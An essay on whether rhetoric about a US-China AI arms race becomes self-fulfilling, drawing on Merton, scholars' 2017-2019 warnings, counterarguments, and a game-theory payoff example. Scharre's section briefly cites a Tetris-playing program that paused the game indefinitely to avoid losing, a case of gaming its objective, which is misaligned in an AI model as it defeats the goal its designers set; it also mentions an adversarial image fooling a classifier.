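# Warnings that AI arms-race rhetoric would become self-fulfilling

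## What the warning claims and how it can be tested

On 1 September 2017 the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, told an audience of students that whoever led in artificial intelligence (AI) would rule the world. His remark became a stock quotation for the idea that countries are racing to develop AI. Between 2017 and 2019 a group of scholars warned that such talk was dangerous in itself, because governments that believed they were in an AI race might act accordingly and so start one. American officials have since made winning that race a declared policy aim, so the warning can now be checked against the record.

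Putin was speaking on the Day of Knowledge, 1 September, when the Russian school year begins. He was holding an "open lesson" in the Yaroslavl region with an expected online audience of more than a million schoolchildren, according to the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017). His opening remarks focused on competition and did not mention AI. He called competition "always strong and even fierce" and urged the students to outdo Russia's competitors abroad, adding that he meant competitors and not enemies.

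AI came up later. Putin called it the future of all humankind and said it brought "colossal opportunities, but also threats that are difficult to predict". Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, gives the famous line as "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." People who quote the passage usually stop there, but Putin went on to say that it would be "strongly undesirable if someone wins a monopolist position", and that if Russia took the lead it would share its know-how with the whole world, as it already shared its nuclear technology. Fox Business' *Russia's Putin* reported that he also predicted that drones would fight future wars and that a side that had lost its drones would have to surrender.

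Even the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN reported Putin's remarks on monopoly, sharing and drones, in Wang's *Putin: Leader in artificial intelligence will rule the world*. But within ten days Levine (2017), in *Russia, AI, and the future of war*, observed that the reassuring part had disappeared "in the din", and connected the alarm with Russia's recent record of unsettling the West. The speech can also be read as an objection to monopoly from a country that did not expect to win, which fits the facts rather well. Russia had "little presence in mainstream AI research" at the time, according to Quartz's *Vladimir Putin sees global monopolies and drone wars within artificial intelligence*. Putin attacked foreign dominance of AI again at a later conference in Moscow, in terms that GZERO Media's *Putin takes aim at West's AI monopoly* took as a critique of the West.

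François Hollande, then president of France, had expressed the same idea in March 2017, when he said that the nations which mastered AI would be "the powers of tomorrow", as Ifri's *Artificial Intelligence, The New Chess Piece Of Geopolitics* recalled. Putin's version came at a better moment. In July, China's State Council had published a national AI plan, and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, had quarrelled in public with Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg over whether AI was dangerous. Musk and other technologists were also calling for a ban on autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon was looking to AI to keep its forces ahead. The War Zone's *Putin Says Whoever Has the Best Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* described the speech in the context of these events. Three days after the speech, Musk wrote on Twitter that national competition for AI superiority was the "most likely cause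 of WW3", as Gajanan (2017) reported in *Elon Musk Believes This Will Be the Most Likely Cause of World War III*. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), credited Putin with bringing AI to the forefront of international politics.

### One word, three contests

On its own, Putin's sentence is an example of race framing, which describes AI development as a contest between countries that one of them will win. It also presents the contest as zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. The lines people leave out suggest that the contest need not be zero-sum, because a leader who shares the technology with everyone does not deprive other countries of it.

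An arms race is a competitive build-up in which each side arms mainly because the other does. Two countries that both spend heavily on AI because it is useful are not in an arms race, however similar their spending looks. A security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to respond, can turn parallel spending into an arms race even if nobody wants one. Racing conduct is what states do once they are racing: they speed up, cut safeguards, restrict their rivals and refuse joint limits.

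"Race" can refer to at least three different contests over AI, and the evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The military contest is over weapons, surveillance and command. Its limits are hard to define because AI is a general-purpose technology. Horowitz compared it to electricity or the combustion engine, and pointed out that the same kind of image recognition can tag holiday photographs or sort video from military drones. Specialists have disagreed about what to call this contest. *The Algorithms of August* (2018), from the Washington think tank CNAS, predicted many AI arms races among many countries rather than a single one between the United States and China. Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) argued that there was no AI arms race, only military competition with its own dangers.

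The prizes in the economic contest are income, market share and the spread of AI through industry. The main competitors are companies seeking profit, and coming second can still be very profitable. Almost anyone can also claim to be ahead or behind. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* says there are so many statistics, and so little agreement on which matter, that "an artful selection can present whatever story one wants".

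The last contest is to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. It now has its own literature, including collections such as Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). The rough reasoning is that AGI could do AI research and so help to build better AI, which would do the research better still. A country that built AGI slightly before its rivals might therefore quickly gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate them all. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that the mere possibility of this could set off an intense security dilemma, and that fear of a rival's victory could drive otherwise responsible governments to gamble with safety. They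 also report doubts that a country could gain such an advantage. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could preserve nuclear deterrence even against a superintelligent opponent, and other analysts expect espionage to wipe out any lead.

Even who is racing is in dispute. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an argument that the actual AGI race is among companies, most of them American, and that the story of a US–China race for dominance began as a fiction.

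The ambiguity matters because a speaker can use the urgency of one race to argue about another. The law and security publication Lawfare quotes the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, saying of military AI that "speed wins". It also quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who, when he announced a hearing in May 2025, cited the race with China as a reason not to burden AI developers. Hegseth was talking about weapons, while Cruz was talking about regulating companies. A commercial boom that followed the proclamation of a military race would not make that proclamation come true.

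### Merton's bank and the three-part test

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a belief, false when first held, that causes the behaviour that makes it true. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) illustrates the idea with an invented bank that is flourishing in 1932 when depositors hear a false rumour that it is insolvent and queue to withdraw their money. No bank holds enough cash to repay all its depositors at once, so every withdrawal leaves less for the others and gives them a better reason to join the queue. The bank fails, which makes the rumour true.

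Another of Merton's examples, about arms, is nearly the same as the AI warning made about seventy years later. The leaders of two nations believe that war between them is inevitable. Each responds to the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" moves of its own, the stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps to cause one.

*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, a research review by Biggs (2011), describes a process in which someone believes something, acts on the belief, and so makes it true. The far more ordinary possibility is that the belief was true all along. To tell the two apart, Biggs asks whether the outcome would have changed if the belief had been different and everything else the same. He also requires that at least some of those involved misunderstand what is happening. In a bank run, for example, depositors think they are responding to a failing bank and do not see that their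 own withdrawals are making it fail.

Applying the example of the insolvent bank to an AI race gives three conditions, and the warning has come true only if all three hold.

1. The race was absent, or weaker, when people first proclaimed it.
2. The proclamation changed what governments did.
3. That behaviour produced the race.

The words "or weaker" in the first condition relax Merton's requirement that the original belief be false, because nobody can say exactly how much racing was under way in 2017. Biggs meets the same problem with police who charge an unruly crowd, where it is unclear whether the crowd was peaceful beforehand. He sets aside the crowd's true nature and asks whether it would have gone home if the police had held back. For AI, there is at least some testimony about the starting point. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* quotes Michael Griffin, a US under secretary of defence,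 as saying in 2018 that there might be an AI arms race "but we're not yet in it". The remark is stronger evidence because Griffin was asking for more investment in AI at the time, but he was one official speaking only about the military contest.

The second condition fails if race talk only justified actions that people would have taken anyway. Biggs raises this objection to Merton's main application, racial discrimination. White Americans who denied Black Americans a decent education said they thought Black Americans were less intelligent. Biggs suspects that this belief was a rationalisation for hatred and fear, in which case correcting it would not have improved Black Americans' education. Likewise, a government can cite a race with China to justify help it already wanted to give its AI companies.

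There are reasons to expect governments to act on such a belief before they have good evidence for it. A bank depositor loses little by withdrawing too early but may lose everything by waiting too long. Officials who think that a rival with AGI could dominate them face the same lopsided choice. Some people also gain by spreading the belief, but on Biggs's account it can still be a self-fulfilling prophecy so long as the audience takes the claim as a plain description of the world.

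The third condition is the most demanding, because a race needs at least two competitors. If Washington speeds up and Beijing does not respond, or responds for reasons of its own, the rhetoric has had an effect but has not been self-fulfilling. It could still cause some of the harm that the scholars feared. Scharre denied that an arms race existed but warned that the perception of one could lead competitors to cut corners on testing and deploy unsafe systems. Thilo Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) likewise argued that the race makes technical precautions less likely whether it is "a mere narrative or a harsh reality".

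### Why the warning is hard to score

Merton's bank illustrates the idea well but is doubtful as history. Biggs reviewed the statistical work on American bank failures, including the Chicago panic of 1932, and found little evidence that runs often destroyed solvent banks. The banks that failed had differed from the survivors beforehand. Sound banks could survive a run, even after suspending withdrawals, because their large depositors were better informed and did not panic. In school experiments, researchers persuaded teachers at the start of the year that certain randomly chosen pupils had special promise, and those pupils scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on intelligence tests. But most teachers' expectations are accurate to begin with. Although self-fulfilling beliefs exist, a belief that looks self-fulfilling may have been accurate from the start.

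The AI warning has its own difficulties. It is conditional, claiming that a dangerous race becomes more likely if race framing takes hold, so events could not have tested it had the framing died out in 2018. It also lacks a deadline. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, but that it may feel compelled to if the race narrative takes hold. That fear is reasonable, but the forecast's condition is still unmet nine years after Putin's lesson, and events cannot refute the forecast as long as the condition could still be met later.

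A warning may also change behaviour in a way that prevents what it predicts. In a footnote, Merton called this a "suicidal prophecy", the counterpart of the self-fulfilling prophecy. If governments had listened to the scholars and chosen restraint, the absence of an arms race would have looked like a failed prediction. Telling a heeded warning from a mistaken one requires evidence that officials heard it and changed course.

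If a race does come, it will be almost as hard to interpret. Merton wrote that self-fulfilling prophecies perpetuate a "reign of error", since the prophet points to the outcome as proof that he was right from the start. An official who announced an AI race in 2018 and a scholar who replied that such announcements would cause one can both claim the same race as vindication. The order of events and governments' reasons for acting could settle which of them was right.

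Those reasons may have little to do with rhetoric. Companies could race for profit alone, and states could race for AI's military uses even if they had never heard Putin's line. Rapid technical progress is an especially hard rival explanation to rule out because it would encourage both the rhetoric and the racing. As AI systems improve, politicians talk more about a race and governments have more to gain from one, so rhetoric and racing would increase together even if neither caused the other.

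Biggs describes three ways researchers on self-fulfilling beliefs get around this. They can change people's beliefs in an experiment and observe the effects, study natural experiments in which everyone now knows the original belief was false, or follow a case through time, measuring the starting point, then the belief, then the outcome. For AI, the nearest equivalents are survey experiments that vary the language of rivalry, past arms races that began with a mistake about the enemy, and dated records of government decisions. Experiments give the clearest proof that a belief can have an effect, but they cannot show how common false beliefs are outside the laboratory. Biggs also treats their results as a lower bound, because it is hard to make people adopt a belief. A paragraph in a questionnaire exposes people to much less of the language of rivalry than years of presidential speeches do.

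## What scholars warned between 2017 and 2019

Warnings about an AI arms race came before warnings about arms-race rhetoric. In 2015 prominent AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter against autonomous weapons, quoted in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. They wrote that humanity had to choose between starting a global AI arms race and preventing one, and that a race was "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons. In the Asilomar principles, drawn up at a conference in California in January 2017, researchers opposed an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons and asked development teams to cooperate so that nobody cut corners on safety. Both warnings were about what governments and laboratories might build, not how people described it.

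In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, dated 15 November 2017, less than three months after Putin's lesson, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge assessed the risks of the race narrative as well as those of an actual competitive race (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018). Separating the two allows for the possibility that the narrative does harm even if no race follows. The risks they named were corner-cutting on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict. They also asked what AI researchers could do about these risks, and looked for ways to describe the rush towards powerful AI that would encourage collaboration. The paper shared the best paper award at a new conference on AI, ethics and society in 2018.

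Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the rhetoric reflected real shifts in strategy, since industry laboratories were competing for a small pool of talented researchers and China had announced that it meant to lead the world in AI. Their warning therefore fits Merton's strict definition, which requires a false belief, less well than the looser version, in which the race was real but weaker than the rhetoric suggested. Ó hÉigeartaigh later became much more critical. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race with the United States to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The two views are consistent, because the earlier paper was about leadership in AI generally and the later remark is about superintelligence specifically.

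Thilo Hagendorff cited the Cambridge paper in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* and described how the harm would come about. He argued that when people think of research as a fierce competition, they come to see ethical considerations as "impediments" to remove, and research groups and companies talk to each other less. But he also wrote that in practice an AI race "has long since established itself", which, if true, means the warning was already too late in 2019.

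### A real rivalry, badly described

Several of the best-known critics of the phrase "AI arms race" did not doubt that the United States and China were competing. The analyst Elsa Kania called the arms-race idea "too simplistic" in *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race*, published in Defense One in April 2018. She pointed out that AI is a loose name for many techniques, and that its near-term military uses included cyber security, video analysis, logistics and maintenance. Fully autonomous weapons were hardly imminent, she argued, and commanders might not want to give up control to them. She added that AI could affect national security most through lost jobs and rising inequality, which weapons counts don't measure.

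Kania nevertheless described a good deal of military competition. The Pentagon had begun to use algorithms against the Islamic State, the Chinese army was working on drone swarms and decision aids for submarines, and Russia wanted smarter missiles. She thought the United States should compete harder by recruiting talent and funding long-term research. She expected bans and traditional arms control to fail because much of the technology was commercial and openly shared, and compliance would be hard to verify.

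Kania suggested a more modest remedy, in which the major militaries could agree on standards for testing AI and on fail-safes. Her model was the permissive action link, a device that stops anyone from arming or launching a nuclear weapon without authority. The United States developed these links during the Cold War and later shared the technology openly. Kania feared accidents and miscalculation but never claimed that talk of a race would cause a race, so she belongs with the critics of the phrase rather than with those who expected it to come true.

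Kania also noted that opponents of military AI freely used the phrase "arms race" themselves. In March 2018 leading researchers called for a boycott of a South Korean university and its defence industry partner, accusing them of trying to "accelerate the arms race". Some of the people who most feared an arms race were therefore helping to spread language that may be hazardous.

*Beyond The AI Arms Race*, a November 2018 book review by Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding, was the first of these texts to centre its argument on a mistaken belief. It assessed *AI Superpowers* by Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who had run Google's operations in China. Lee argued that China would soon match or overtake the United States in AI. He thought the hard research was mostly done, so success would now depend on ambitious entrepreneurs and huge quantities of data, and China had plenty of both.

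The reviewers disputed each step. Deep learning, the method behind the AI boom, had come from a long and continuing series of small and medium-sized innovations, which favoured the country with the stronger basic research. Data about Chinese shoppers helps a company predict what they want, but it is much less clear that it helps with anything that would shift the military balance. Chinese government plans also tended to deliver less than they promised. A semiconductor fund announced at $150 billion had invested only $12 billion since 2014, while Samsung spent nearly $27 billion on its chip business in 2017. The reviewers criticised two analysts for citing the $150 billion figure as evidence of a Chinese edge, including Kania, who disliked the phrase "arms race" but still overrated China.

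Zwetsloot and colleagues worried about the effect of such overestimates on policy. They argued that exaggerating China's advantages would worsen an "increasingly zero-sum conversation", and that a return to a Cold War mindset could lead governments to deploy accident-prone weapons too early or to let dangerous capabilities spread. This resembles Merton's original pattern and the American overestimate of Soviet missiles in the late 1950s. Lee had warned against arms-race thinking in his last chapter, but the reviewers thought this was "too little, too late" in a book with that title, and noted that *The Economist* had summed up its thesis with a headline predicting Chinese victory.

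Two months later Ryan Hass and Zach Balin gave the fullest account of how the framing could reinforce itself. They wrote in Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence* that Cold War and arms-race language had done "more to conceal than clarify". If each country sees the other's every advance as its own loss, neither has much reason to work on shared problems or learn from the other's experience. The two militaries already faced a security dilemma. As AI entered their weapons, each country might take control of its own companies' innovations and hide more of what it was doing, which would alarm the other further.

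Hass and Balin said that public statements and national plans from both governments had reinforced the dynamic. They quoted Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, as saying that when China announces that it will surpass the United States, "you're going to get a response from the United States". By then the response included tighter screening of Chinese investment, scrutiny of academic exchanges, tariffs and more prosecutions for economic espionage.

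Hass and Balin also thought the framing hid what the two countries had in common. Of roughly 4,500 companies working on AI, about half operated in the United States and a third in China, and one much-cited forecast put the two countries' combined share of the money AI would add to the world economy by 2030 at 70 percent. Both would have to deal with job losses, and both could gain from working together on medicine or weather forecasting. Hass and Balin wanted the two leaders to say jointly that they would manage the competition and cooperate where both benefited. They urged Americans not to exaggerate the threat, since Chinese researchers were not "ten-foot-tall giants" and Beijing's plan was "more ambition than achievement to date". They also recommended investing in education and immigration, and coordinating export controls with allies.

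Justin Sherman, a cybersecurity fellow at the think tank New America, was most concerned about the damage Americans would do to themselves. In *Don't Call It an 'Arms Race'*, published by Nextgov in March 2019, he objected to treating American and Chinese AI development as two national programmes isolated from each other. Chinese companies had invested billions of dollars in American AI firms, American companies relied on Chinese manufacturing, and researchers in both countries wrote papers together. He argued that a government that ignored these links would cut its own universities and businesses off from money and knowledge.

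Unlike most of the others, Sherman named a policy that he thought the framing had already produced: the Trump administration's proposal for sweeping export controls on AI. He called the proposal one sign of the framing's "real-world, problematic effects". He also cited the worry of Jack Clark, then at the AI company OpenAI, that controls meant to separate military from civilian AI would very likely contain errors. Sherman gave no evidence that officials had proposed the controls because they believed in a race. They might have wanted the controls anyway, because Chinese theft of American intellectual property was, as Sherman agreed, a serious problem. He wanted the national security establishment to drop the phrase "arms race", but also to investigate more cybercrime and impose sanctions on Chinese organisations caught stealing.

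These recommendations make the warning harder to test. Restricting a rival is one form of racing, yet Hass and Balin supported coordinated export controls, Sherman supported targeted sanctions, and Zwetsloot and colleagues supported measures against illicit technology transfer. A new American restriction on China therefore confirms the warning only if it is broader than the critics would have accepted, or if officials adopted it because they thought they were in a race.

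### Why the perception of a race might be enough

Paul Scharre, of the think tank CNAS, gave the plainest warning in an April 2019 essay for Foreign Affairs. He urged government officials to tone down their rhetoric about an AI arms race because such talk "could easily become self-fulfilling". He argued that each country faced less danger from falling behind than from the perception of a race, which could push everyone to deploy unsafe systems.

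His argument starts from the fact that AI systems were powerful but unreliable, and failed in ways their makers did not foresee. A program playing the video game Tetris learned to pause the game just before the last brick fell, so it could never lose. Researchers had made an image-recognition system mistake a plastic turtle for a rifle by adding subtle swirls to its shell. Testing such systems thoroughly takes time, and even ordinary military software can fail unexpectedly. When F-22 fighters first crossed the International Date Line, their computers crashed.

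Scharre then asked readers to imagine a government developing an AI system that could break into an adversary's computer networks undetected. Whoever deployed such a system first would gain a great advantage, so officials might cut testing short if they suspected that the adversary was building one too. A government that believes other countries are rushing ahead can start to rush even if those countries are nowhere near a breakthrough. Its rush then gives them a real reason to hurry, which makes the belief come true.

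Scharre cited as an example Michael Griffin's 2018 remark that America was not yet in an AI arms race. He was troubled that Griffin had shown no sign of concern about the risks. Scharre recommended more money for safety research, government teams that would attack AI systems to find flaws before deployment, and talks with China and Russia about which uses of AI were too dangerous. He was more hopeful about agreements than Kania was, because the United States and the Soviet Union had limited some nuclear delivery systems that both considered destabilising.

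Heather Roff, a researcher at Cambridge, warned that arms-race rhetoric could lead to war, a worse outcome than the accidents Scharre feared. *Dealing realistically with the artificial intelligence revolution* (Mecklin, 2019) introduced her article for an issue of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that appeared within weeks of Scharre's essay. Roff held that competition in research and adoption across whole economies is not an arms race. If governments described it in military terms, they might adopt policies that would "escalate rivalry between states and increase the likelihood of actual conflict". Scharre's concern was that the framing would lead to haste, and haste to accidents. An untested system could fail in a crisis and start a war, so the two dangers could be linked, but their early signs would differ. Signs of the danger Scharre described would appear in testing budgets and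 release schedules, while signs of the one Roff described would appear in the general state of relations between the countries.

In the same issue, Chris Demchak, a scholar of cyberspace, agreed that there was no new arms race but drew nearly the opposite lesson. According to Mecklin, she saw AI as speeding up an older contest between a rising China and the United States, and thought that people worried about an arms race should worry more about what Chinese dominance would do to the existing global order.

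By the end of 2019, arms-race language had reached presidential politics. Andrew Yang said in a Democratic debate that the country was potentially losing the AI arms race to China. Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, replied that the framing was "both wrong and counterproductive". Their main objection was that a race needs a finish, and it was far from clear what "winning" at a toolbox of statistical methods would mean for a country. They suspected that the anxiety had less to do with AI than with American self-doubt, as with earlier fears of the Soviet Union and Japan.

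Alexander Pascal and Tim Hwang still thought American leadership in AI was imperative, and wanted the United States to outpace its rivals in military applications. They thought leading included writing rules that others would accept and spreading the benefits. They called for official talks with China and Russia on AI in nuclear command and control, and for joint work by American and Chinese researchers. They added that a country that thinks it is in an arms race will be much less willing to share data and software for problems such as climate change or disaster response. Talk of a finish line has since become easier to take literally, because AGI can be seen as one, but the objection to such talk still applies to the economic contest.

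### Whether there was a race at all

These authors all disliked the phrase, but for different reasons. Roff thought it false, as did Pascal and Hwang. Kania considered the competition real but thought the phrase too narrow to describe it, and Hass and Balin thought it left out half of the relationship. In his 2019 essay, Scharre warned about the perception of a race, which would be dangerous whether or not the race was real. Two years later, in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, he took up the question of whether there was one.

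Scharre used the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race as abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more nations, driven by competition between them. Historically, military budgets had grown by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation. In an arms race they grow by more than 10 percent, and sometimes by 20 or 25. Bloomberg Government estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7 percent of a budget of more than $700 billion. Scharre concluded that this was far too little for an arms race. In a later interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, he put AI at roughly 1 percent of the defence budget and said the real contest was over which military could adopt the technology successfully.

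The figures are a good reply to people who compare AI with the naval race before the First World War, but they are weaker evidence against the beginning of a race. For AI alone to raise a $700 billion budget by 10 percent in one year, AI spending would have to rise from $5 billion to $75 billion. Almost any new technology would fall short of Wallace's test in its early years, however frantically governments were pursuing it. The estimate also covers one country in one year, while the test requires growth rates in at least two countries. Most investment in AI was private, which Scharre considered a further reason not to speak of an *arms* race. It is also a reason not to expect a military budget to reveal a race of some other kind.

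Scharre preferred to call the situation a security dilemma, and he described two ways it could leave everyone worse off. One is a competition in speed. If one side lets machines make battlefield decisions faster than people can, its opponent may have to do the same, until neither side's leaders can follow or stop the fighting. Financial markets have already had a similar problem, when automated trading contributed to "flash crashes", which are sudden, steep price swings. Regulators responded by halting trading automatically when prices moved too fast. States have no regulator above them, so they would have to agree on such limits themselves.

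The other is a race to the bottom on safety, for which he gave a real example. The programme developing the V-22 Osprey, a tilt-rotor aircraft, carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. In April 2000 that effect caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The case shows that a military will cut testing under pressure, but the pressure came from a schedule and a funding deadline, not a foreign rival. If armed forces skip tests for ordinary bureaucratic reasons, even a terrible AI accident would not by itself show that race talk was to blame.

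In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre also cites the political scientist Charles Glaser, who argues that competing is sometimes rational for a state even when its rivals will arm in response. Critics of race framing seldom mention this argument, which implies that showing race talk caused racing is not enough to show that the racing was a mistake.

### The case for alarm

The other side of the argument had more famous advocates. On 1 November 2017, two weeks before the date on Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's paper, Eric Schmidt spoke at a CNAS conference on AI and security. He was executive chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and chaired the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon. Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) reported his forecast that China would catch up with the United States by 2020, surpass it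 by 2025 and dominate the industry by 2030. *Google Exec* (2017) reported that he expected this to happen unless America changed its mindset. Paul Scharre interviewed him on stage, according to the transcript in CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017).

Schmidt also disliked the term "arms race", because he thought it limiting to define AI as a weapon. His forecast nevertheless became a standard text for people who used the term. Its three dates were the milestone dates in the plan the Chinese government had published that July, and he predicted that Beijing would meet its goals and go somewhat further. China aimed to reach a world-leading level in some fields of AI by 2025, whereas Schmidt predicted that it would be "better than us" by then.

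A month later, the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017) welcomed the speech as a wake-up call. Some people in the military and in Silicon Valley had scoffed at the Chinese plan because they thought China could only copy. The commentary countered that Chinese programmers routinely won international machine learning competitions, and that Baidu had built an outstanding speech-recognition system a year before any Western firm. If Americans were underrating China, correcting them was accurate reporting, and it would be unfair to call it dangerous rhetoric.

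Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, wanted China's progress to be a "Sputnik moment", a shock like the Soviet satellite of 1957 that would start a national effort. He and Schmidt later led the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up to recommend a strategy. RealClearPolicy's *US Leadership in AI Not Guaranteed, But Possible* (2020) quotes their judgement that the country was "in danger of losing its global leadership in AI". Schmidt mainly wanted more money for research, and argued that China would lead the world unless the United States spent billions of dollars more on it (Vanian, 2020, *Former Google chief Eric Schmidt warns of China's "high-tech authoritarianism"*).

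The longest statement of the case came in August 2020, when Schmidt and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison published *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?* through the Belfer Center. They wrote it "to sound an alarm" about a race that the United States "can and must win". They argued that China was already a full peer and gave pages of figures. WeChat Pay had 900 million users in China, while Apple Pay had 22 million in the United States. Chinese teams had taken the top five places in an international facial-recognition contest in 2018. China had filed two and a half times as many AI patents as the United States that year and was producing nearly three times as many computer science graduates.

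The figures are impressive, but some are weaker evidence than others. Many concern consumer products or raw quantities, and Allison and Schmidt acknowledged that patents differ in value and that the United States still led in breakthrough research. They also relied on the comparison between Chinese data and Saudi oil, which Zwetsloot and colleagues had objected to two years earlier because most data sets answer only narrow questions. In 2017 Schmidt had expected China to catch up by 2020, but in 2020 he and Allison expected the United States to keep a narrow lead for another five years before China caught up and quickly passed it.

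Those who framed AI as a race had a deeper worry about the kind of government that would benefit. AI could help the Chinese Communist Party watch and manage 1.4 billion people, and might give it a model of rule that other governments would want to copy. Critics of race framing did not dispute this danger, and Scharre devoted a good part of his own essay to Chinese surveillance and its export.

The two sides agreed more than they seemed to about the effect of the rhetoric. Allison and Schmidt wrote that Americans had to recognise a serious competitor in order "to get our competitive juices flowing", and compared the country to a marathon runner who goes faster in company. They were counting on race talk to change what the government did, which is the second condition of a self-fulfilling prophecy. The people raising the alarm believed in this effect at least as firmly as those warning against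 alarm. They disagreed about whether the extra speed would come from better research or from skipped tests.

The two men did not want a race without limits either. They noted that the nuclear arms race had eventually reached a stalemate, in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed, and admitted that they could find no equivalent for AI. They urged Americans and Chinese to look for safer alternatives together. Pascal and Hwang had likewise found support for dialogue with China and Russia in the interim report of Schmidt's own commission, and complained that this part had received too little attention. Presumably an alarm is easier to report than a proposal for talks. Crispin Rovere was less ambivalent. The title of his February 2020 article, cited in CSET's *Mainframes*, a study of how people describe AI, states flatly that the AI race is an arms race.

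The strongest point in favour of those alarmed by China's progress is the timing. Allison and Schmidt traced China's surge to March 2016, when a program from Google's DeepMind beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Hass and Balin, who opposed race framing, gave the same account. More than 280 million people watched the match, most of them Chinese, and the Chinese government's plan followed in July 2017, before Putin's lesson and Schmidt's forecast. It is hard to see how American race talk could have started the Chinese effort, though it could still have made that effort larger, more military or more secretive.

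### What the warnings predicted

None of the critics gave dates or quantities for the harms they feared, and most wrote that something "could" or "might" happen. They reasoned mainly from the logic of competition and from Cold War examples, and the export controls Sherman mentioned were the closest any of them came to a documented effect. Some of the harms also have other possible causes. *The Algorithms of August*, a 2018 article in Foreign Policy, pointed out that as more countries gain a stake in regulating AI, more of them will have reasons to act alone. That would be true even if nobody mentioned a race. The warnings can still be reduced to five predictions about what would follow if race framing took hold, none of which Kania made.

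1. **Race language hardens.** Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding predicted that exaggerated accounts of China's strength would make an already zero-sum conversation worse. Official documents should then move from talk of leadership or competition to talk of winning, and should describe the rival as stronger than the evidence warrants.

2. **Governments and developers cut safety work and regulation.** Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh named corner-cutting on both safety and governance. Scharre predicted shortened testing and early deployment, chiefly in the military, and Zwetsloot and colleagues feared accident-prone weapons. Hagendorff expected precautions to lose out in research generally. The prediction fails if safety rules weaken for reasons unconnected with rivals, such as cost or lobbying.

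3. **Rivals respond in kind.** This is Scharre's prediction above all, since he thought that a government which believed others were rushing would rush as well. Hass and Balin expected each side to develop countermeasures, take control of its innovators and disclose less. It requires evidence from Beijing as well as Washington, and evidence that Chinese officials were reacting to American words or actions.

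4. **Cooperation suffers.** Hass and Balin expected the two governments to lose interest in working on shared problems, and Pascal and Hwang expected less sharing of data and software. Sherman predicted that the two technology sectors would come apart. Hagendorff applied the same idea to research groups and companies. Successful agreements reached while race language was at its height would count against it.

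5. **The risk of conflict rises.** Roff made this prediction most directly, through policies that escalate rivalry, and Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh listed it among their risks. Hass and Balin feared rapid escalation if American and Chinese forces met in a crisis with AI in their weapons, though they attributed that danger to the speed of the machines more than to the language. It is the hardest of the five to check, because a risk can rise for years without a war.

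## Formal models and simulation games: when belief in a race creates one

A numerical example can illustrate Scharre's claim that a country may start rushing because it thinks others are rushing. Suppose two states each choose between racing and restraint, which here means keeping safeguards and accepting joint limits. The table shows one state's payoffs on an arbitrary scale, where higher is better.

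| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains | 4 | 0 |
| State races | 3 | 2 |

Each state does best if neither races (a payoff of 4) and worst if it holds back while the other races (0). Racing yields 3 if the other state restrains and 2 if both race. Neither knows what the other will do, so each weights these payoffs by how likely it thinks its rival is to race. A state that sees a 20 percent chance of its rival racing can expect 3.2 from restraint (80 percent of 4) and 2.8 from racing (80 percent of 3 plus 20 percent of 2), so it restrains. If it comes to believe the chance is 40 percent, it can expect 2.4 from restraint and 2.6 from racing, so it races. Restraint is the better choice only if the state thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to restrain.

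The rival may have intended all along to hold back. But once it sees the other state racing, it does better to race too, getting 2 instead of 0. Both states then get 2 when they could have had 4, and whoever put the chance at 40 percent appears to have been right.

Talk has this effect only near the tipping point. If it raises a state's estimate of the chance that the other side will race from 10 to 30 percent, restraint still comes out ahead, 2.8 to 2.7. A state that already puts the chance at 50 percent will race regardless of what anyone says. So even if the warning is correct, a lot of race talk could have no visible effect until a state is close to the tipping point, when a little more could have a large one.

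If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing brings a state 5 instead of 4 when its rival restrains itself, and 2 instead of 0 when its rival races. Racing is then the better choice whatever the state believes about its rival's intentions, so talk about those intentions changes nothing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. They call the original version a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a hare alone. The scholars' warning applies only in a stag hunt, because in a prisoner's dilemma the two states would race even if nobody talked about a race.

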